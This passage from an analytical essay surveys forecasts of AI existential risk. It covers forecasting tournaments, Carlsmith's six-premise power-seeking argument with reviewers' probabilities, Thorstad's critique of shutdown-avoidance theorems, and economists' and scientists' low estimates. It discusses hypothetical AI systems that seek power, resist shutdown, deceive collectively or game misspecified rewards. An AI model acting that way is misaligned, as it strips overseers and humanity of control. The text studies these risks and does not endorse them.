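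In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave AGI by 2070 only a 13 per cent chance. Superforecasters now appear to expect it sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed them in the spring of 2026. Assuming AGI comes before 2100, the median superforecaster gave it an even chance of arriving by 2047. The two surveys defined AGI differently and may have had different respondents, so the difference between their results doesn't measure a change of mind. But a superforecaster who kept every other opinion from 2022 and accepted the earlier date would presumably put the chance of extinction closer to 1 per cent than to 0.2 per cent.

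Even then 1 per cent is low, and the other reason is that several teams thought killing everyone would be difficult. One noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, and that the tribes alone are twice the tournament's limit of 5,000 survivors. Another argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Forecasters also expected people to defend themselves, and some thought that governments would regulate AI effectively or that nobody would give it control of critical systems. Some participants replied that people would hand over control because doing so would be much more efficient, and that a hostile AI might need to succeed only once.

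The argument about remote survivors is a good reason to put the probability of extinction well below that of catastrophe, but it doesn't apply to a future in which people survive and permanently lose control of what happens to them. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that the tournament asked about extinction and catastrophe separately. No question covered lasting disempowerment without mass death, so the tournament's extinction medians are probably lower than the same people's estimates of existential catastrophe in Ord's sense would have been.

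The superforecasters did not treat the risk from AI as negligible. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The only exception was at the end of the tournament, when superforecasters allocating $50 billion from scratch put AI second, after nuclear weapons. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the questions assumed that the resources would go to existential risks, so even someone who thought all such risks negligible would have had to divide the resources among them.

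### The sceptics of 2023

Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for concern. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together a smaller group for longer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

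The sceptics read a set of essays on AI risk, questioned specialists from organisations including DeepMind, and had a call every two weeks with a member of the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The two groups still disagreed, with the sceptics' median for existential catastrophe by 2100 rising from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the worried group's falling from 25 to 20 per cent. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to the government and public attention to AI that followed the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had told them.

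The sceptics' median of 0.12 per cent, about 1 in 830, reflects how the institute chose them. It recruited people who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in the XPT and had explained their reasoning well. This almost guaranteed a low median, so the figure isn't new evidence that good forecasters think the risk is low. The study does show that these sceptics kept their low estimates after spending two working weeks on the opposing case.

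The sceptics' individual forecasts varied widely, from one in a billion to 3 per cent at first and from one in a million to 2 per cent at the end. One sceptic's forecast rose only because they corrected a typing error, which may have been the one in a billion figure. The sceptics' final average was 0.46 per cent, nearly four times their median, because a few of them gave much higher figures than the rest.

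The event was also narrower than the phrase "existential catastrophe" suggests. It covered only extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. It would not include a world in which AI ran a thriving economy and several billion people had no say in it. The sceptics gave a higher median, 1 per cent, for a less final disaster in which AI kills more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group's median for that disaster was 32 per cent.

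#### Their reasons

The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100 was 90 per cent, slightly higher than the worried group's 88 per cent. The groups disagreed about what would follow. Some sceptics argued that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long list of tasks would still require humans. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the worried group.

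The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. These disagreements reflected broader differences in how the groups reasoned. Sceptics tended to reason from how slowly the world usually changes. Worried participants pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and feared that humans would die out too once something cleverer existed. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

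Sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations. One of the most useful questions the study identified was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. As an example of an informative question, they describe a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the chance of some development at one in five. If the development happens, she raises her estimate to 3.4 per cent, and if it doesn't, she lowers it to 0.4 per cent. At least half the participants in each group had a question at least roughly that informative. An update of that size matters to the sceptic, but at about half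 an order of magnitude it is small compared with the distances between the proposed cutoffs.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study disagreed about how much the sceptics' resistance proves. One thought that an argument that doesn't persuade clever people with good forecasting records is extremely likely to be inadequate, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Another replied that the sceptics have the easier job because they can point out that nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone, while anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument.

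The first commenter has a point, but the sceptics' distrust of theory limits it. People who discount arguments with many steps would have kept their views whether or not this one was sound, so their refusal to change their minds is better evidence of their policy towards such arguments than of this one's quality.

#### The longer view

The groups nearly agreed on the risk of the broader set of harms over the next thousand years. The worried group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. The question defined a major decline in the human population as a fall of half, and very low average well-being as below 4 on a scale of 10. The sceptics' figure is much higher than their 0.12 per cent for the narrower event by 2100, because the question covers both more kinds of harm and a longer period. If the yearly risk were constant, 30 per cent over a thousand years would amount to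 about 2.7 per cent between 2023 and 2100. That is more than 20 times 0.12 per cent, so on this assumption most of the increase would come from counting more kinds of harm. But sceptics who expected humans to stay in charge until 2450 probably put less of the risk before 2100 than a constant rate would, and then the longer period accounts for more of the increase.

Several sceptics denied that their figures were reassuring. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another thought that governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity as they would to a 25 per cent chance. Neither would accept the Low Risks Argument, even though the study chose them for their low estimates. A critic who uses the sceptics' median to dismiss AI risk needs a cutoff that at least some of the sceptics would reject.

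### The expert panel in 2026

The institute has since set up a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who answer new questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also puts questions to superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the ninth round, Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

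In Wave 9, panel members estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios, using the XPT's threshold of 10 per cent of humanity dying within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

If progress is slow, the median expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 per cent. The smallest figure, about 1 in 1,250, is eight times Buffon's cutoff.

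Faster progress multiplies the risk by more than twelve for the nearest date and by five for 2050 and 2100. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10 per cent threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into taking protective measures.

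An overall estimate would need a weight for each scenario, including intermediate progress. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in an earlier round gave a slow scenario by 2030 a 28 per cent chance and a rapid one 23 per cent. The institute later corrected how readers should interpret those figures, so using them as weights would be unwise. If the risk under intermediate progress lies between the risks under slow and rapid progress, the overall figure for 2030 must be between 0.08 and 1 per cent, a range of about one order of magnitude.

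Panel members thought lesser harms far more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Since the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts here, the low extinction estimates they gave in 2022 seem to reflect doubt that the harm would grow from dozens of deaths to billions, rather than a general belief that AI is safe.

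The panel's experts also estimated the risk of catastrophes on the same scale from any cause. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and still about 30 per cent if it is slow.

### Why 2022 and 2026 do not form a series

Whether AI experts' medians rose or fell between 2022 and 2026 depends on which figures are compared. Their median for AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12 per cent in 2022. In 2026 it was 10 per cent assuming rapid progress and 2 per cent assuming slow progress. But for 2030, their 2026 median was 1 per cent assuming rapid progress, nearly three times the 0.35 per cent that AI experts gave in 2022.

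The difference between the 2022 and 2026 medians could come entirely from a change in who was asked. The 2022 medians come from about 30 AI specialists who had joined a long tournament on threats to humanity. The 2026 medians come from a much larger panel that the institute recruited to forecast AI's general progress and effects. The survey after the XPT gives a small example of this effect. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among all of them and 0.225 per cent among those who answered the survey, although nobody's forecast had changed.

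Participants in the XPT gave one figure that took account of every way AI might develop, while each of the panel's figures assumes a particular speed of development. The 2030 deadline was also about eight years away when the XPT ended and about four and a half years away when Wave 9 closed, so an expert who thought the yearly risk had stayed the same should have given a lower figure in Wave 9.

The XPT and Wave 9 events are similar but not identical. The XPT question covered deaths caused by AI, whereas the institute describes the Wave 9 catastrophe as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in another. A nuclear war that began after an AI system gave a false warning might count as "AI-related" but not as "directly caused by AI". Panel members disagreed about such cases. Some wrote that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is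 hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate.

Wave 9 had no question about extinction, so it gives no newer figure to set against the superforecasters' one in a million for 2030.

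## Low estimates reached by multiplying premises

The philosopher David Thorstad put the probability of one kind of AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 2 in 10 million, less than a quarter of the lowest group median in the forecasting studies. The figure is the product of six probabilities, one for each step toward the catastrophe, and it is so low mainly because two of those probabilities are very low.

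### Carlsmith's six premises

The steps come from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which Joseph Carlsmith drafted in 2021 as a senior research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. The paper concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, military strategy or scientific research. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand reasonably well what they could do with more power.

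The table gives Carlsmith's probability for each premise by 2070, assuming that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
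| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives 0.051, or about 5 per cent. A summary of the report, *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, notes that Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent a year later.

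The multiplication is valid because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI turns out to be hard to control, and that two bad events both happen if it does and neither happens otherwise. Each event then has a probability of 50 per cent, and the chance of both is also 50 per cent. Multiplying 50 per cent by 50 per cent would wrongly give 25 per cent. The correct method multiplies the 50 per cent chance of the first event by the 100 per cent chance of the second given the first.

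Carlsmith's event is also narrower than AI catastrophe in general. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for the probability of an existential catastrophe in which all six premises are true. That excludes catastrophes caused by deliberate misuse of AI, and disasters that kill many people without permanently disempowering the rest. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave 30 per cent for Carlsmith's event and about 35 to 40 per cent for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. Thorstad's probability for AI catastrophes of every kind must also be at least as high as his 2 in 10 million, and it could be much higher.

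### Thorstad's figures

The form for reviewers, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for "rough subjective" probabilities. Thorstad's answers, in the order of the premises, were 75, 20, 0.1, 30, 0.5 and 98 per cent:

0.75 × 0.20 × 0.001 × 0.30 × 0.005 × 0.98 ≈ 0.00000022

This is 0.00002 per cent, or about 1 in 4.5 million. Thorstad's 75 per cent for Timelines is higher than Carlsmith's 65, so he was not sceptical about the technology itself. The small factors are 0.1 per cent for Alignment difficulty and 0.5 per cent for Disempowerment. The Disempowerment figure means that if power-seeking AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, he would expect humanity to lose power permanently in one case in 200.

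Carlsmith's total is about 233,000 times Thorstad's. Their disagreement over Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment accounts for a factor of 32,000, and the other four premises for a factor of about seven.

In his review, Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith's case for Alignment difficulty depends heavily on this idea. Thorstad also doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. These objections support low probabilities for both premises, but the total depends on the exact probability given to Alignment difficulty, and they don't explain why it should be 0.1 per cent rather than 1 or 5 per cent.

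| Change to Thorstad's answers | Total | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00002% | 1 in 4.5 million |
| Disempowerment raised to 10% | 0.0004% | 1 in 227,000 |
| Alignment difficulty raised to 10% | 0.002% | 1 in 45,000 |
| Both raised to 10% | 0.04% | 1 in 2,300 |
| Both raised to Carlsmith's 40% | 0.7% | 1 in 140 |

Someone who thinks both premises are 90 per cent likely to be false, and otherwise agrees with Thorstad, therefore arrives at a total 2,000 times as high as his, though most people would call that person a sceptic too.

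Thorstad's answer may still be reasonable, since anyone who spreads their belief over millions of distinct possibilities has to give some of them tiny probabilities. But being 90 per cent sure that a premise is false is very different in practice from being 99.9 per cent sure, and a form that asks for rough figures is a poor way to tell the two apart.

### What Thorstad has argued since

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) gives a much fuller case against Carlsmith's argument but no probability for the premises or the catastrophe. He neither repeats nor withdraws the figure from his review. He also states the premises as separate claims rather than making each conditional on the ones before it. That suits a paper about whether the claims are true, but multiplying their probabilities would not give the kind of estimate Carlsmith makes.

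The paper's main point is that the argument needs a much stronger claim than its supporters usually defend. Power may well help an agent reach its goals, but the agent won't necessarily pursue it regardless of the consequences. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To threaten humanity, an AI system would have to care so little about disempowering humans that it would do so to gain power.

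Supporters answer that training can easily give a system the wrong goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen but thinks these examples depend on very simple systems. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

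A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do when it could act. It shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but not that it would be reliably unwilling to carry one out. Thorstad (2024) grants in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that a superintelligent system might understand morality without being moved by it, but says that those who fear this must argue for it.

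He also disputes a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that can enter a room with several further options or shut itself down for good. For any set of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the possible states favour entering the room as favour shutting down, because the room contains more states. They conclude that agents will tend to resist shutdown and conjecture that agents will also gather resources at others' expense.

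Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. Either this works, and designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. He adds that shuffled rewards are little evidence of the values that training is likely to produce. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road far above robbing her, and although someone could have the opposite values, that doesn't mean Thorstad came close to having them.

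The Dreamland argument considerably weakens the theorem as evidence for catastrophe. But refuting an argument does not show that its conclusion has a probability of 0.1 per cent. How far the probability should fall depends on where it started. Thorstad has written, in an exchange about longtermism, that strong and initially implausible claims need extensive argument before they deserve a nontrivial probability. A reader who shares that principle and finds dangerous misalignment implausible from the outset can keep a very low estimate, while one who regards the goals of future AI systems as an open question might move from 40 per cent to 20 after reading the same paper.

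The paper also barely discusses Disempowerment, one of the two small factors. It concentrates on Alignment difficulty and on whether misaligned systems would seek power, and mentions doubts about Disempowerment only as an argument other critics could make. If a reader accepted Thorstad's 0.1 per cent for Alignment difficulty but kept Carlsmith's 40 per cent for Disempowerment, the total would be about 1 in 57,000, eighty times Thorstad's total.

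### The other reviewers

Twelve reviewers allowed Open Philanthropy to publish their comments. The table lists them and Carlsmith from the lowest total to the highest. Some totals differ from the product of the probabilities in their row because reviewers could give an overall figure without calculating it from the premises.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
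|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
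| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | | | >77% |

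The totals span about six and a half orders of magnitude, mostly because Thorstad's is so low. The next lowest total from a named reviewer is 0.4 per cent, about 18,000 times his.

The anonymous computer scientist's total deserves little weight, partly because readers can't trace it to a named person. The reviewer also put the chance that permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity would be an existential catastrophe at far below 0.1 per cent, which the published table of reviews flags as a possible misreading. If Carlsmith's 95 per cent replaces that answer, the reviewer's other answers allow a total of up to about 0.5 per cent, but the total would probably be much lower because the reviewer's answer for Disempowerment was "far below 1 per cent".

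Garfinkel shared Thorstad's doubts about instrumental convergence and thought developers might find it easy to select for AI systems that don't seek power. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, expected people to correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, with help from other AI systems, unless progress was explosive or many systems kept up a shared deception. He also thought systems that escaped correction would probably have values only subtly different from ours, and perhaps better ones. He therefore gave only 50 per cent to Catastrophe, the premise that humanity's permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe. His answers imply a 1 per cent chance of that loss.

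Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's totals also depend on when they expected powerful AI. If Garfinkel became certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and changed nothing else, his total would rise from 0.4 to about 1.4 per cent. The same change would raise Aschenbrenner's from 0.5 to about 2 per cent, but Thorstad's only from 2.2 to 2.9 in 10 million. Faster progress in AI is therefore a reason to revise the first two estimates, but it hardly affects Thorstad's unless it also changes his mind about alignment or disempowerment.

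### Whether splitting the event makes it look unlikely

Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland all suspected that multiplying premises pushes the total down. People are reluctant to call anything 99 per cent likely, so they lower the probability of every step a little, and the reductions compound. Six steps at 90 per cent each give 53 per cent, and six at 80 per cent give 26 per cent. One reader of the reviews pointed out that anybody could add trivial conditions, such as that the vacuum of space hasn't collapsed in the meantime. Ten such conditions, each given only 99 per cent out of modesty, would cut the total by about a tenth.

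People may also fail to imagine the earlier premises as true when they judge the later ones. Someone who has just supposed that AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage should also suppose whatever weaknesses in human institutions allowed it. If they picture today's defences instead, their estimate for Disempowerment will be too low.

Soares also objects to the choice of event. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he calls 5 per cent "much too low". He thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, so the probabilities multiplied together should be those of the conditions for survival. Lifland makes a similar point about the number of developers. He argues that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to consider whether a particular system will take over, when they should consider whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys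 such a system. If twenty developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of deploying one, the chance of at least one doing so would be 64 per cent.

Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state matters, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future would require considering too many other things, including human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that one could ask which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe without asking which would be ideal.

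There may also be routes to catastrophe that bypass a premise. Soares expected a response so incompetent that humanity could fail even if alignment was not especially hard. Someone who gives the Alignment difficulty premise 0.1 per cent has judged one route very unlikely, but must still estimate how likely disaster is if alignment is only moderately hard and a developer is careless. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a round-up of responses to a book on AI extinction, likewise objects to critics who find one doubtful step in one scenario and conclude that things will probably be fine.

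The reply to these objections is that an event that requires many things is improbable unless each of them is very likely. If a catastrophe requires six things, it can't be more probable than the least likely of them, and leaving some unstated doesn't change that. A vivid story can easily seem more plausible than it is, and splitting it into steps is one of the few ways to notice. Merging the steps has its own bias, because someone gripped by the whole story can avoid saying which part they believe.

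Two reviewers provide some evidence of how large the bias is. Garfinkel's answers multiplied to 0.4 per cent, which surprised him. He said he would have predicted a couple of per cent, about five times as much. He thought that multiplying so many premises might have biased the result downwards, and Carlsmith was sympathetic. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44 per cent, but he gave 65 per cent overall, partly because he distrusted the multiplication. When the forecasting company Good Judgment surveyed 21 superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises in 2023, it added a question about this problem.

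Thorstad's figure is low mainly because he gave very low probabilities to two premises, Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, and not because he lowered every premise a little. If he had been certain of the last three premises (High-impact failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe), his total would still have been 0.015 per cent, because he gave Alignment difficulty only 0.1 per cent. If he had instead been certain of Alignment difficulty and kept his other answers, the total would have been 0.022 per cent. Either low probability is enough to produce a very low estimate, and he chose both because of specific disagreements with Carlsmith. A correction as large as Garfinkel's would raise Thorstad's total to about one in a million, which is Borel's cutoff. Reaching Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000 would take a correction of about 450 times, which would require him to change his mind about alignment,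 disempowerment or both.

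## Economists and AI scientists who put the risk very low

Thorstad had to give six probabilities on a form. Most prominent sceptics have given their views in blogs, interviews and debates, which don't require such precision. Some state a number, some offer a bet or a comparison from which a reader can work one out, and others refuse to give one. Among economists, the lowest figure for a clearly defined event is Noah Smith's 0.1 per cent for extinction, from December 2025. The AI scientist Yann LeCun's comparison with asteroids implies a far lower probability, around one in a million or less, but he did not convert the comparison into a number himself.

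### Economists who state a number

Smith writes the economics blog Noahpinion. According to *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira's transcript of an early 2026 interview, Smith had earlier put the chance of total extinction at 0.1 per cent. He added that he might have given 1 per cent for the collapse of civilisation. His new estimate was about 10 per cent for extinction or collapse. He set no deadline for any of these estimates.

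The tenfold rise in Smith's estimate seems to refer to collapse, so it would be wrong to say that his estimate of extinction rose a hundredfold. When Liron Shapira, the host, suggested 5 per cent for a collapse with no recovery, Smith said he didn't know enough to give a useful number. He still thinks a superintelligent "machine god" is very unlikely to kill everyone, because it would have so little reason to. He changed his mind when he considered that an obedient AI agent, which he calls a genie, could design a virus for an angry teenager.

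Smith's 10 per cent estimate is not very well supported either. He reached it partly by arguing with several chatbots, which started at 1.5 per cent and raised their estimates as he "badgered" them. Someone who had pressed them for a lower figure might well have ended up below 1 per cent.

The estimate from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is less clear. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, from July 2024, Shapira gave Hanson's probability of doom as under 1 per cent and his own as about 50 per cent. The wording is Shapira's, and "under 1 per cent" could mean 0.9 per cent or one in a billion. According to older second-hand reports, Hanson gave a probability of about 1 per cent to one scenario, in which a small group builds an AI that rapidly improves itself and takes over the world. For AI disasters of every kind, including those involving computer emulations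 of human brains, the same reports give a range of 1 to 50 per cent. Hanson also reportedly thought that a 1 per cent chance of destroying the world justified precautions.

Hanson's better-documented statements are about how to respond to AI risk. In September 2019 he told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that it was the wrong time to put much effort into the problem, because people would know more later and the money had other uses. Someone could accept that argument and still put the risk at 10 per cent. In an April 2023 magazine essay, which Panickssery (2023) quotes in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson argued that people's fears of AI grow to fill the gaps in their knowledge. That may explain why some estimates are too high, but it doesn't establish the right one.

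When a reader pressed for more precise figures, a pseudonymous blogger who is sceptical about AI risk gave 1 in 1,000 for a catastrophe that kills about a billion people and 1 in 500,000 for extinction. The blogger put little trust in either figure.

The published summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey combines the economists on the panel with the other experts, so no separate median for economists is available. That round also had no question about extinction.

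### Risks that economists assume in models

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has published the best-known economic models of AI and existential risk. He chooses the risk percentages in them as inputs, to find out what a society should do if the risk were that high, so they are not his forecasts.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), his simplest example supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent risk of human extinction for every year that people use it. Society chooses how long to run AI before stopping for good. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income always adds the same amount of well-being, the best choice is to run AI for 40 years:

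income grows by a factor of e^(0.10 × 40) ≈ 55

probability of survival = e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 0.67

In one case of Jones's model, people become about 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, as many economists think, the best choice can be to stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. The annual risk is the same in both cases, so people who agree on how dangerous AI is could use the model to justify either racing ahead or stopping soon.

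Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), uses the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death. In the United States this is roughly $10 million. Removing a 1 per cent risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's income per head. The calculation has no cutoff for small probabilities, so removing a one in a million risk would still be worth $10 a person, or about $3.4 billion for the whole country.

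According to Smith, Jones told him that he now expects the dangerous effects of AI to arrive before the really good ones. The remark is about timing and includes no numerical estimate.

### Bryan Caplan's bet

Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, made a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will very probably kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, because Yudkowsky could not collect after the world ended. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

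People sometimes treat the bet as proof that Caplan thinks the risk is negligible, but it shows much less than that. It pays him a real return of about 5.5 per cent a year if the world survives. Let q be his probability that AI ends the world by 2030, and r the real return he could have earned elsewhere. He breaks even when

200 × (1 − q) / (1 + r)¹³ = 100

If Caplan could have earned 2 per cent elsewhere, the bet was worth taking as long as he put the probability of catastrophe below about 35 per cent. If he could have earned 5 per cent, that probability had to be below about 6 per cent. He may well believe the true figure is one in a million, but he would have made the same bet at 1 per cent.

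### LeCun's asteroid

LeCun won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was chief AI scientist at Meta and later founded AMI Labs. According to press reports in April 2024, he considered AI less likely than an asteroid to end humanity. The comparison gives no period, so turning it into a number means choosing one, along with a published estimate of asteroid risk. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next hundred years. By that estimate, LeCun's probability would be below about one in a million per century, the same number as Borel's cutoff.

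The result depends heavily on what counts as the asteroid. Ord also gives the chance of an impact for two sizes:

| Diameter of asteroid | Impact in an average century | Impact in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 km | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Over 10 km | 1 in 1.5 million | Below 1 in 150 million |

The figures for the next century are lower because astronomers have tracked nearly all the large asteroids and found none on course for Earth. If "asteroid" means any rock over a kilometre wide and the period is an average century, LeCun's ceiling is 1 in 6,000, which is above Buffon's cutoff. If it means only the largest asteroids and the period is the next century, the ceiling is 1 in 150 million, which is lower by a factor of 25,000.

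Ord's one in a million is the most sensible figure to use, and neither end of that range is a good reading. LeCun was talking about an asteroid that wipes humanity out, which an impact need not do, and Ord's figure is a probability of the catastrophe itself. If the impact of an asteroid 1 to 10 km across had a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction from that size in the next century would be 1 in 12 million. Some lists of doom estimates credit LeCun with "less than 0.01 per cent", a ceiling a hundred times Ord's figure. This seems to be a loose reading of the same remark.

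LeCun's more recent comparison is much weaker. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he called any guess a wild one but thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In the XPT, the median superforecaster put extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.074 per cent. In a separate study of nuclear risk, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance, and nuclear experts 5 per cent, that nuclear strikes would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Depending on which of these outcomes he had in mind, "a lot less" might mean 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. He may not have changed his mind, since something less likely than an asteroid is also less likely than a nuclear war. But his latest comparison alone doesn't support an estimate as low as one in a million.

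LeCun has made other dismissive remarks without giving a number. The AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes him calling the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". He has also said that a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly superhuman almost overnight, is utterly impossible. In *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a commenter asked whether he had ever claimed that the threat was zero, or even below 0.1 per cent. The commenter took him to mean that the problem looked manageable and that people could reconsider later if things went badly. This reading is reasonable, and it makes his position more moderate than the asteroid comparison suggests.

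Grady Booch, a well-known software engineer, likened the chance of AI doom to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move to one corner and suffocate him. A room of 30 cubic metres holds about 1.6 × 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. If the corner is an eighth of the room, the chance that all of them are there at once is about 1 in 10 to the power of 1.4 × 10²⁶. Taken literally, Booch's comparison puts the risk far below even Monton's cutoff. He was surely being rhetorical, because no evidence about AI could justify that much confidence.

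### Those who give no number

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI's abilities, holds a quite different position from LeCun, with whom he is often grouped. In *p(doom)*, an essay written after he testified to the US Senate in May 2023, Marcus says he isn't very worried about extinction because he finds it hard to construct a realistic story in which everybody dies. But he doesn't trust that argument much, since people also failed to imagine aircraft and nuclear weapons. He sees "no solid argument that the number is zero", or even that the risk is infinitesimal.

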